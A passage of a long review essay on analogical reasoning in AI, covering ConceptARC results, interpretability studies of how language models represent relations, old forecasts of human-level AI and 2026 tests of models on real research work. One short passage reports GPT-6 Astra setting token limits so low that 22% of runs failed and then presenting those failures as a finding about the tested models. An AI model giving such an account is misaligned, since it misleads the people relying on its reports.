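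The models' rules also varied from run to run. When Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 of the grids, each model's rule fell into the same class all three times for only about 55% of those grids. Over its four text settings, o3 found the intended rule at least once for 412 of the 480 grids, or 86%. So one unintended rule is weak evidence that a model lacks the concept. It seems that o3 usually had the concept available but didn't reliably use it instead of a coincidental pattern.

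A model's written rule might also differ from the process it used to produce its grid. The rule matched the accompanying grid in over 90% of cases, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that the model used the rule.

### Undeserved low scores on images

When given the tasks as images, the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. When it could run code, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the grids but drew only 29.2% correctly. Gemini's figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. Running code helped o3 most, probably because it could use image-processing software to measure the picture.

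This fits the finding in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* that most failures on similar picture puzzles were failures of perception. There, models did significantly better when they first described each picture separately in words and then looked for the rule. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) adds that even a five-year-old's vision benefits from hundreds of millions of years of evolution. A model that fails a picture puzzle a child can solve may therefore still reason well. The argument is convincing for images, but it doesn't explain why the models also wrote unintended rules when they received text.

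### Do unintended rules show that competence is missing?

The argument that they do goes roughly like this:

1. The ConceptARC puzzles are simple uses of basic concepts, and people usually see the concept.
2. A model that sorts shapes by color code has missed the concept, because the codes are arbitrary and the designers could have numbered the colors differently.
3. A rule that depends on an accident stops working when the accident is absent.
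4. So the model's score overstates how well it would handle the same concept elsewhere.

Beger and colleagues also worry that, in practice, people will find it hard to work with a system whose concepts they don't share. They accept that unfamiliar patterns can be an advantage in some fields, such as the study of proteins.

One reply is that people use shortcuts too. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers to the original ARC puzzles, using data from over 1,700 people and two open-weight models. They searched for short computer programs that produce the same wrong grids and found one for about half of the answers. Both people and models tended to adopt rules that were too simple or fit only some of the examples. In one puzzle, every shape should turn blue except the odd one out, which should turn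 red. The most common wrong answer colored the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two examples but not the third. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, likewise found that people who got a puzzle wrong often arrived at the same wrong grid.

So people sometimes use shortcuts too, but both studies examined wrong answers, while Beger and colleagues' main finding is about correct ones. LeGris and colleagues found that people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. People's success rates had a correlation of only 0.30 to 0.34 with each model's, while the models' correlations with one another were 0.49 to 0.82 (counting one model at three levels of effort).

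The comparison also gave digits to the models but pictures to people. A person given rows of digits might well notice that the larger number is always the right choice. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They reply that they are questioning the assumption that a high score on the digits shows human-like abstraction, and that this assumption can be wrong whatever people would do with digits.

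Another reply is that more than one rule always fits a handful of examples. Gemini's sorting rule fit all the examples it had, and Moskvichev and colleagues admit that a few of their puzzles have more than one reasonable solution. LeGris and colleagues found that 1.7% of the human errors they could reproduce came from rules that fit every example but give a different answer to the test. For Qwen3.5-27B, the stronger of their two models, the figure was 6.7%, though on a smaller set of puzzles.

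This reply supports the models' logic but weakens the case that they reason like people. When several rules fit the examples, the solver has to decide which features matter, and people making analogies prefer connected relations, as Gentner described. A model that gives color codes the same weight as position doesn't share people's preferences, even if no example contradicts its rule.

Millière and Rathkopf reply that a different concept may work just as well as a human-like one. They call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that a model's solution can't be general because people would have solved the problem differently. A network that added numbers by a method no human uses would still be competent at addition, provided the method worked for any numbers, which a memorized table of sums would not.

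In a rough check using Beger and colleagues' figures for text with code, o3's rules led to the right grid about 96% of the time when they were the intended ones and about 55% of the time when they were unintended but fit the examples.

Those rules therefore generalized much less well, even to another grid from the same puzzle. The check is partly circular, though, because the answer key is based on the intended rule, so any other reading counts as wrong. A fairer test would use tasks where success doesn't depend on guessing what the designer intended. The ARC-AGI-3 games come closer, since a player either wins or doesn't, and the best models now win them.

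### Tests on newer models

Beger and colleagues also ran a small test of whether GPT-5.2 relied on the digits. As with the scrambled alphabets, they changed an arbitrary convention, this time by replacing the digits with symbols such as ! and &. Over two runs on public puzzles, the model's average score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. Some of its success evidently depended on the digits, either because it used numerical coincidences or because it had practiced with the usual format. But it kept most of its score, so numerical coincidences can't explain most of its success.

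In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell asked whether models that solve a puzzle can use its rule in other ways. A model had to do five things, each in a fresh session:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it
- invent a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backward from an output to a possible input

On 400 public puzzles, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 got 84–89% of the ordinary grids right but passed all five tests on only 38–58% of the puzzles. On 50 new puzzles, none of the five models in the study passed all five tests more than 8% of the time.

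Passing all five tests is a demanding standard. If the chances were independent, a solver with an 87% chance of passing each test would pass all five only about half the time. The study didn't give the five tests to people, and it ran most of the models at low reasoning effort. It therefore shows that the models were inconsistent, but not that they were less consistent than people.

Sometimes a model wrote a program that solved the puzzle but then made a mistake in another test. On the public puzzles, only 21% of those mistakes agreed with the model's own program. In those cases, the model may have been following a different rule that also fit the examples. In the rest, it had stated a working rule and then failed to follow it. This counts against both the idea that the models were applying an equally good concept of their own and the idea that they had missed the concept altogether. Mitchell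 suggested to Quanta Magazine that deep understanding might simply mean understanding something along many such dimensions at once.

### ConceptARC-100

The original ConceptARC puzzles have been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on them. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles. In November they published ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 puzzles, 100 for each concept, all checked by hand. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids, so a rule that works by luck has more chances to fail.

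The study tested eight open-weight language models, whose results other researchers can reproduce, but no leading proprietary model, so it provides little evidence about GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The best of the eight, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48% of the test grids right. Each puzzle had ten test grids, and the model solved at least one for 93% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23.17%.

Mondorf and colleagues interpret this as a failure to apply rules consistently. Partial rules that work on some grids and not others would produce this pattern, but so would occasional mistakes. A solver who understood every rule but had a 10% chance of a mistake on each grid would get all ten right for only 35% of the puzzles. Without human scores for comparison, it is hard to judge how low 23% is.

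Qwen3.5-27B scored 83% on puzzles about the center of something but only 36% on "same and different" and 33% on counting. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the unusual way their puzzles display counts may have made counting harder. The low score on "same and different" is stronger evidence against human-like analogy in this model, because those puzzles require comparing objects with one another.

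They also trained a small network from scratch on the puzzles. Its accuracy on the test grids rose from 18% with three examples per puzzle to 77% with 24. Extra examples rule out more wrong rules, so the result suggests that three examples left this network with too many possible rules. People usually manage with about three, presumably because they start with better guesses about which rules are likely.

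Finally, Mondorf and colleagues looked at how Qwen3.5-27B represents the puzzles internally. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer turns what the model has read so far into a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded these lists at the end of the third example and compared them across puzzles. They took one puzzle, a second that shared some property with it and a third that didn't, and checked whether the second puzzle's list was more similar to the first's than the third's was. By chance, it would be more similar half the time.

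In the early layers, puzzles with a similar layout were closest together. In later layers, closeness depended most on the operation, such as moving, recoloring or removing objects. At the layer where this effect was strongest, two puzzles with the same operation were closer 73.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% for two with the same ConceptARC concept. Among puzzles that looked about equally similar, the figure for operations fell only slightly, to 71.6%.

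So the model formed an abstraction that goes beyond surface similarity, but its representations grouped the puzzles more by "moving things" than by "inside and outside." We can't tell whether this is less human-like, because nobody has measured how people mentally group the same puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues also didn't show that the model uses this grouping to find its answers. They propose testing this by changing the numbers inside the model and seeing whether it then applies a different operation.

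## How language models represent relations internally

Other researchers have already run the kind of test that Mondorf and colleagues propose, changing the numbers inside a language model to see whether its answers change, but mainly with analogies much simpler than ConceptARC's, such as pairs of opposites. SME and Copycat can map one situation onto another because people programmed them to. *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (2024) points out that nobody built anything similar into language models, so if they can do this, the ability is a by-product of general learning.

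### Relations as steps between words

In 1973 the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed that concepts are like points in a space, and that a relation is the step from one point to another. Suppose each word has just two numbers, with man at (1, 1), woman at (1, 2), king at (5, 2) and queen at (5, 3). Then

king − man + woman = (5, 2) − (1, 1) + (1, 2) = (5, 3) = queen.

The step from man to woman is the same as the step from king to queen, so the four points form a parallelogram, and king − man + woman = queen. Real systems give each word a list of hundreds of numbers, called a vector, and learn the numbers from which words occur near each other in text. Sums like this one became famous in the 2010s, when researchers found that they worked on some real word vectors.

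Vector analogies work less well than the famous example suggests. If queen were at (5, 5), the sum would still give (5, 3), which is closer to king than to queen. Linzen pointed out in 2016 that this often happens, and that programs get the expected answer only because they exclude the words in the question. Peterson, Chen and Griffiths found in 2020 that a cruder rule, choosing a word similar to the third word in the question, predicted people's answers better overall.

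In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) asked whether the theory was wrong or people were not very good at completing analogies. They gave six language models the 846 problems from the 2020 study and recruited 390 people to rate the answers. Five of the models got slightly higher average ratings than people, by at most 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. When asked what goes with "child" as "inexperience" goes with "novice", people most often said "youth", while the models said "immaturity", which the raters preferred. The models' advantage came from the many uncommon, weak answers that people gave, and it disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers.

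They then used GloVe, a set of word vectors separate from all six models. When a model's answer fitted the parallelogram better than people's answers did, raters tended to prefer it. Similarity to the third word didn't have this effect.

The support is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because it comes from GloVe and not from inside the models. Liu and colleagues also measured parallelograms in the internal representations of four open-weight models. Those parallelograms predicted the ratings much less well, with coefficients between 0.033 and 0.094, compared with 0.193 for GloVe (0 would mean no connection). The parallelogram seems to describe good answers better than it describes how a model finds them. But the researchers tested only the models' representations of individual words, and a model might represent the relation separately.

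### Copying a relation from one run to another

Language models are mostly transformers, networks that keep a vector for each token and revise it layer by layer. Attention heads are the parts that move information from one token to another, and a large model has thousands of them. Activation patching is a way to find out which heads carry a relation. For opposites, it works like this:

1. Run the model on examples of the relation, such as hot → cold and big → small, followed by clean → ?, and save what each head produces.
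2. Run it again on examples that show no consistent relation, such as house → cold and eagle → small, followed by the same question.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace one head's output with the saved version.
4. See how much more probable the answer "dirty" has become.

If the probability rises a lot, that head was carrying information about the relation.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, used this method on several models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the smallest, GPT-J, they added together the average outputs of the ten most influential of its 448 heads to get one "function vector" for each task. They then gave the model a single word with no examples, so it couldn't tell what the task was. On six tasks, including opposites, French translation and capital cities, GPT-J got 5.5% right on its own and 57.5% when they added the function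 vector to its internal state. Llama 2 70B went from 8.2% to 83.8%. These percentages cover only words that each model got right after seeing ten examples.

Function vectors trigger further computation, so they can turn words into their opposites, which the fixed step of a parallelogram cannot do. If adding a vector v to "hot" gave "cold", and adding it to "cold" gave "hot", then adding it twice would lead back to the start. That means 2v = 0, so v is zero and adding it changes nothing. Todd and colleagues found that adding a function vector in a late layer had little effect, presumably because too few layers remained to carry out the task.

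So these models represent some relations separately from the words that illustrate them, and these representations affect their answers. The evidence is strong because it comes from interventions. The details are less certain because patching results depend on the choice of prompts, how much of the model researchers replace and how they measure the effect, according to *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026). Some relations are harder to locate than others. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) found that, in three small models, patching affected synonyms the least.

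### Changing the format

If a function vector represented only the relation "opposite", it should be the same whatever the format of the question. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this on seven relations in two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models. They presented each relation as English word pairs, as word pairs in another language and as multiple-choice questions. A relation's function vector from the open-ended word pairs had almost nothing in common with its vector from the multiple-choice questions.

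The team also searched for heads whose output stayed similar whenever the relation was the same, regardless of format. Summing these heads' outputs gave a "concept vector". In all four models, the five best heads for concept vectors did not overlap with the five best for function vectors.

To compare the two kinds of vector, Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a mix of examples of opposites and French translation, followed by the word "salty". Without intervention, the model favored the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. The table shows which token gained the most when they added a vector for opposites.

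| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French word pairs | The start of a French word, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple-choice questions | An opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The concept vector is more abstract than the function vector but affects the model's behavior less. It strengthens a relation that is already in the prompt and can hardly introduce a new one. An earlier study, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), gave Llama 3.1 70B a word without examples. Adding a function vector led to the right answer 58% of the time, compared with 2% for a concept vector. Concept heads may detect the relation and function heads then act on it, or the concept heads may only be a backup. Either way, these models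 represented "opposite" abstractly but mostly answered by a route tied to the format of the question, whereas human-like abstraction would have to play a larger part in producing the answer.

### No general idea of "next"

The 2025 study also looked for "previous" and "next", the concepts that letter puzzles depend on. Opiełka and colleagues scored each head by how closely its output followed the concept rather than the format. The best score was 0.75 for verbal concepts such as "opposite" but only 0.16 for "previous" and "next". Llama 3.1 70B still got 98% right at naming the next or previous item in a familiar list, such as the days of the week. It seems to have learned the order of each list without a general concept of "next" that it could apply to a new one.

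This would explain why older models did badly with scrambled alphabets. On letter puzzles from Lewis and Mitchell's study, the same model got 35% right with the ordinary alphabet, 10% with two letters moved and 0% with ten moved. But 35% is a poor score to start from, and Opiełka and colleagues appear to have used only 20 puzzles per alphabet. Their method also detects a concept only if it appears as a simple similarity between vectors, so it may have missed a more complicated representation of "next".

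### Finding a relation and failing to apply it

In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on analogies that also require facts, such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", where the answer is George Orwell. They dropped a question if the model couldn't name both books' authors, or if it could answer without the first pair. Errors on the remaining questions were therefore probably errors in using the analogy.

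The researchers first blocked the last position in the sentence, where the model produces its answer, from drawing on particular earlier words. Blocking "Persuasion" made little difference, but blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" made the model much less accurate. They then decoded what the model represented at "Jane Austen" and "1984". It represented facts about Austen and the book whether or not it answered correctly, but the relation "author of" was present much more often when the answer was right.

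Lee and colleagues tried to repair the wrong answers in two steps. First they swapped in a different opening pair with the same relation, one that had led to a correct answer elsewhere. This fixed 32–38% of the errors, depending on the model, which suggests that in those cases the model had failed to extract the relation. For the errors that remained, they copied the model's internal state at the second name, "Jane Austen" in the example, to the word "as". This fixed 26–38% of them. In those cases the model had apparently extracted the relation, but it hadn't reached the part of the sentence where the model needed it. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because they reported the best result of all the layer combinations they tried.

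For people, by contrast, finding the relation is usually the hard part of such a problem, and applying it is fairly easy. The 2025 study by Opiełka and colleagues also suggests that models can find a relation but fail to apply it, since the concept vector was sometimes right when the model's answer was wrong. Gemini's failures on ARCANA after it had found the right analogy fit this pattern too, though much more can go wrong in drawing a grid than in naming an author.

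Lee and colleagues also tested models on stories. Each model had to choose between a story that was truly analogous to the first and one that merely shared its nouns. Inside the model, the researchers looked for pairs of words, one from each story, that were each other's closest match. Their alignment score is

number of mutual matches / number of tokens in the shorter story.

In one example, "water" paired with "air" and "house" with "lungs". The analogous story scored higher when the model chose correctly, and the difference was greatest in the middle layers. When the model chose wrongly, the story with the shared nouns often scored higher.

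Lee and colleagues compare this to the one-to-one correspondence in Gentner's theory. The comparison is suggestive, but the score counts only one-to-one matches, so it can't show that the model prefers them. They also didn't alter the alignment to see whether the model's choice changed.

### Keeping track of roles

The closest thing to mapping that anyone has found inside a large language model comes from a simple task. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern in arbitrary words and asked it to complete a third. The third word repeats the first in an ABA pattern ("pen cup pen") and the second in an ABB pattern ("cup pen pen"). The model completed 95% of the patterns correctly.

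Both of those examples end in "pen", but "pen" has role A in one and role B in the other. Yang and colleagues copied the output of individual heads at that word from an ABB run into an ABA run. If a head carries only the identity of the word, nothing should change. If it carries the role, a model about to complete "hat dog" with "hat" should lean toward "dog". Some heads had exactly this effect, and the study identified three groups that work in sequence:

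- Heads in early layers replace each word with its role, based on which words match.
- Heads in middle layers predict which role comes next.
- Heads in later layers look up which word has that role in the new example.

Yang and colleagues also switched off the heads in each group, starting with the most influential. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they started with the least influential heads in the same layers instead, they had to switch off almost all of them for the same effect. The middle group is largely the same heads that produce function vectors, with a correlation of 0.82.

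This amounts to using variables, which many critics of neural networks thought would have to be built in. The variables are imperfect, because the role heads also keep some information about the specific word. People's reasoning also depends on its subject matter, so this isn't obviously a difference between models and people. The bigger limitation is that the task involves only one relation, "same as".

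### What training produces these mechanisms?

Taylor Webb, who led the 2022 study of GPT-3 and worked on the study of roles, has since tested where such variables come from. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. They measured how often replacing one role with the other inside the network makes it give the answer for the opposite rule. A high "flip rate" means the network actually uses roles.

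Variety in the training data made the biggest difference. The flip rate was near zero after training on 200 different examples and reached 100% with 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 words, it was 5% when the network learned two rules and 95% when it learned ten. When each word always had the same role during training, the networks still scored near the maximum on ordinary test questions, but the flip rate fell almost to zero. With a small vocabulary, these networks failed once the words switched roles. Only the intervention or a changed test could reveal that the networks scored well without competence.

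The network's design mattered surprisingly little. Even a plain network with no attention heads reached a flip rate of 100%, though it learned more slowly than a transformer. More varied training examples changed how the network solved the problem, although Mitchell had argued in 2021 that training on more examples missed the point of abstraction. But Li and Webb reproduced only the heads that infer the rule. Their networks applied the rule by a different method from Llama's, so two transformers can learn different mechanisms even on nearly the same task.

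Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, set up something closer to Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system. They invented two groups of things with identical patterns of relations, and trained networks with a single layer on facts about both. The training data also said which member of one group corresponds to which member of the other, but left out some of these pairs. The network had to work out the missing ones from the relations. (In the standard version there were ten pairs and the researchers held back a tenth of them, which is just one.)

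The networks first memorized the facts, then learned to combine two facts into a new one, and learned the analogy last. Analogy was also by far the most fragile of these abilities:

- With only 100 kinds of relation, the networks never learned it, and in some other runs they learned it and then lost it.
- Weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's connections from growing too strong, sped up learning in small amounts and prevented it in large ones.
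- Medium-sized networks did better than both smaller and larger ones, although deeper networks recovered once the researchers adjusted the learning rate.

The order of training can matter too. According to *Feature Resemblance* (2026), a network that first learns which things are alike and then learns facts about them can extend those facts by analogy. A network trained in the reverse order may fit its training data but fail to generalize.

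When Minegishi and colleagues' networks succeeded, the two groups lined up as parallelograms in the network's internal space, so adding one fixed vector took each item to its counterpart. Liu and colleagues found little sign of parallelograms in large models, but the two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. The invented task has one perfect correspondence and a special symbol that means "find the counterpart", so adding a single vector is enough, whereas natural relations such as "opposite" need more steps. In the language model Gemma 2, corresponding items also moved closer together in the later layers as the right answer became more probable. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that most of this evidence is correlational.

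### Structure mapping, Copycat or neither?

On a simple task, Llama3-70B kept roles distinct, as structure-mapping theory requires. Its attention heads did this with vectors rather than readable symbols. Function vectors show that models can separate a relation from one set of words and apply it to another. These results fit the theory fairly well.

None of the experiments tests systematicity, the preference for connected relations that is the most distinctive part of the theory. Every task had either one relation or several relations with no causal links between them, except the stories, where Lee and colleagues measured only which words matched. A stricter test would give a model two mappings that match the same number of relations, but only one of the mappings would form a connected system. Petersen and colleagues also count retrieval and re-representation (changing a description to improve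 a match) among the processes of analogy. These studies gave the model the source, so they didn't test retrieval, and they didn't look for re-representation.

The resemblance to Copycat is weaker. In the 2025 study by Opiełka and colleagues, the concept vectors grouped prompts mainly by format when the model was given one example, and by relation when it was given two or more. The model's representation of the task improved as it had more examples to compare, as Hofstadter thought it should. But the patching experiments examine how a model predicts a single answer immediately, so it cannot drop a failed interpretation and try another, as Copycat and reasoning models can.

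### How much applies to the leading models?

Nearly all these interventions used models from 2024 or earlier, or tiny networks trained for the purpose. Researchers outside OpenAI and Anthropic can't run them on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 because they can't access the models' internal numbers.

The negative findings are therefore the least likely to apply to newer models. Llama 3.1 70B had no detectable representation of "next" and failed puzzles with scrambled alphabets, but GPT-5.4 solves nearly all of them. It may have a general concept of "next", or it may do without one by looking up each letter in its written reasoning. Patching at a single position couldn't distinguish these two possibilities. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura (2026) argues that the effects in written reasoning are spread over many tokens, and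 traces them from one token to the next.

The positive findings hold up better, even if newer models turn out to work differently. One counterexample is enough to refute a skeptic's claim that a network trained to predict text can't separate a relation from its examples, or that it can't keep track of roles without built-in symbols. Llama 2 was a counterexample to the first claim in 2023, and Llama 3 was a counterexample to the second within two years.

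## What the record says about forecasting general AI

The skeptics who considered analogy central to intelligence seldom quantified their doubts. *AI Progress Estimate*, by the economist Robin Hanson, records the clearest exception. In October 2012 he asked Mitchell how much of the distance to human-level ability her field, analogical reasoning, had covered in the previous twenty years. She said 5%, with no noticeable acceleration.

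### What 5% in twenty years implies

At a constant pace, a field that covers 5% of the distance to human-level analogy in 20 years needs 20 / 0.05 = 400 years to cover all of it. Twenty of those years had passed, so the remaining 380 would end in 2392. Mitchell estimated the distance and the pace but didn't make this forecast, which also assumes that the pace will hold for four centuries.

Hanson had worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993. When he went back to one of the field's conferences, he guessed that work on probability had come 5–10% of the way to human-level ability in two decades, and a few veterans there roughly agreed. He wrote that August that if other areas were similar and the pace held, human-level AI was probably a century or more away, and perhaps "a great many centuries".

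Over the next five years he asked researchers in other areas the same question. The last column of the table shows linear extrapolations of some of their answers.

| Researcher | Area | Progress in 20 years | Change of pace | Years still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 180 |
| Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | – | Over 1,980 |
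| Claire Cardie | Language processing | 20% | – | 80 |
| Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | – | 0 |
| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster | 180 |
| Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster | 380 |
| Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | – | Over 3,980 |

Four more researchers answered 5% or 10%, according to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) calculates a median of 2392 for the whole sample, the same year that Mitchell's answer gives.

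Hanson's sample was tiny and consisted of people he happened to meet. A 2016 survey asked machine-learning researchers nearly the same question, and their answers extrapolate to a median of 2056. Experience explains part of the difference. The median was 2162 for the eight respondents with at least 20 years in their area, compared with 2044 for the 69 with less than ten. AI Impacts suggested that most of the progress may have been recent, so that newcomers had seen only the fast part, or that newcomers may have overrated what they saw. Ten years later, the newcomers' answers look much more accurate.

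### Where the extrapolation goes wrong

There is no natural unit for measuring what percentage of the distance to human ability a program has covered. At the 2012 conference, Hanson was most impressed by a demonstration of a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated 26.7% of its descriptions as true, but only 7.9% as picking out an event that mattered. A researcher could have said that the program had come about a quarter of the way to human level or less than a tenth, depending on which rating they used.

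Mitchell was also measuring a particular research field, in which people wrote descriptions of situations by hand for programs such as SME. Hanson deliberately asked about each area as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier, so that people couldn't redefine it around whatever had gone well. That makes sense for measuring the past, but extrapolating from past progress assumes that the same field, working in roughly the same way, will make the remaining progress. The assumption failed here, because the models that now solve letter puzzles in scrambled alphabets came out of language processing, which by Cardie's estimate was moving four times as fast.

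Choosing the right field would have corrected only part of the error. Cardie's 20% implies another 80 years, to 2093, which also looks far too late. Most of the remaining error comes from assuming a constant rate, which can put a forecast off by centuries even if it gets the remaining distance right. If Mitchell's 5% was right and her field's pace in 2012 matched its average of 0.25 percentage points a year, the remaining 95% would take 380 years at a constant pace, about 48 years if the pace doubled every ten years, and about 29 if it doubled every five.

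Language models took four years to go from 0% to 5% on the first ARC test. Later in the year they reached 5%, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%. At the earlier rate, going from 5% to 100% would have taken another 76 years. When Chollet announced o3's result, he mentioned the four years and said that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating (quoted in Willison, 2024).

To turn the surveys into a date for human-level AI, AI Impacts had to assume that it arrives when the median area reaches human level, which treats each area as advancing independently. Treating them as independent was wrong for several areas in Hanson's table. Analogy, language, explanation and knowledge representation had separate programs in 2012, and language models have since advanced all of them together. The assumption may be right for the rest, since areas such as robotic grasping won't necessarily advance with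 them.

People also easily mistake a test for the ability it is supposed to measure. Skeptics made this mistake if they took the low ARC-AGI-3 scores of March 2026 as proof that models couldn't work out new rules, because some of those scores partly reflected what the harness let a model remember. Optimists could make the same mistake with the high scores that came in September.

### A near-perfect score and ordinary work

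According to Semafor, Chollet told Fast Company in early 2026, when the best models scored under 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, that any rapid improvement would be real progress toward general AI. About six months later, GPT-6 Astra had an almost perfect score.

Some people went further than Chollet had. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived." Marcus replied that Huang had offered no evidence and no definitions. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester agreed that Huang's claim sounded like marketing but accused Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus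 had helped write the checklist definition of AGI that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025, and was now arguing from ten requirements in a bet, several of which Forrester thought looked more like requirements for superintelligence.

The research group Epoch AI gave models some of its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and Epoch judged the results by the criteria it applies to its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because the unmet criteria may be the hard ones. Epoch would have rejected or sent back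 any of these results if an employee had handed it in.

When Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models, it gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A person who had set the token limit too low would quite likely have caught the mistake on seeing the results.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models in November, and again none met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models tended to recycle existing ideas and stick with their first attempt.

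A model family that had learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people need still couldn't do the routine work of a small research organization. This is good evidence against the sufficiency claim, because the games demand more than analogy and mastering them still wasn't enough. Hong and colleagues list picking up patterns from examples, the skill the ARC puzzles are supposed to measure, among the things the models did relatively badly. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart so crowded that it failed to communicate. It is harder to state what makes a set of charts good than to state the one exact rule that fits a grid puzzle's examples, and a computer can't check the quality of charts cell by cell.

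The study is a limited test of general AI. It covers a handful of tasks at one employer and holds models to the standard of people hired because they are good at this work. Most well-educated adults would fail it too, at least in their first weeks. The phrase "on any task" also makes the results sound worse than they are, because Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the October round once Fable 5.1 usually got the chart right at the first attempt. Epoch's staff now leave part of that step to AI. If a study drops tasks as models master them, it will always show models failing.

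Chollet had promised only "real progress", and the results on work tasks are consistent with that. In early 2026, before the games launched, the Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried giving AI his own work tasks, and it failed all of them. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, he gave AI a 5% chance of writing a publishable article from supplied data by the end of 2026, and even odds by late 2028 or early 2029. For moving a finished article onto Epoch's website, where the AI had trouble with the footnotes, he gave it a 10% chance by the end of 2026 and even odds by mid-2028. The models of November 2026 seem to be roughly on his schedule or ahead of it. Over the same months, AI scores on the games rose from almost zero to almost the maximum.

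### Do abilities improve together?

If all abilities rose and fell together, one well-chosen test would be enough to forecast general AI. Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, is useful only as far as their scores move together. Lee breaks the index down by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but 167 in software engineering. The same few models lead in both subjects, so the two abilities plainly have something in common. But the six-point gap between Astra's two subject scores is larger than its four-point overall lead over GPT-5.6, which scored 162.

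The common factor also misses things that matter at work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra share the top of Epoch's index, yet they finished 17 points apart on Epoch's own tasks. Astra's leap on the games, where GPT-5.6 had scored 7.78% with the official harness, barely showed up in another general index, from the firm Artificial Analysis. Users noticed this on the day of the release. In kibae's forum thread *GPT-6 Astra*, x312 pointed out that Astra's score of 61 on that index effectively matched GPT-5.6's and asked whether its intelligence was "insanely jagged". Forecasters could therefore have seen either a revolution or a pause that summer, depending on whether they looked only at the games or only at that index.

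Hendrycks and colleagues' checklist shows this unevenness, but the 2025 profile stops at GPT-5, whose total score of 57% was a poor guide to its performance on paid work. A commenter on Hong and colleagues' post, Foundation's Edge, compared that score with GPT-5's result on the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects, of which it completed 1.7% to a professional standard. The commenter also reported that a scoring method that penalizes uneven profiles lowers GPT-5's total to about 24%. Such a penalty makes sense if weak abilities hold back strong ones, but nobody knows how large it should be, and the lower figure depends on its size.

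### The obstacles people propose now

Analogy now looks less like the obstacle, so people who doubt that general AI is close tend to name others, mainly continual learning, learning from little data, reliability, and handling goals that nobody has spelled out.

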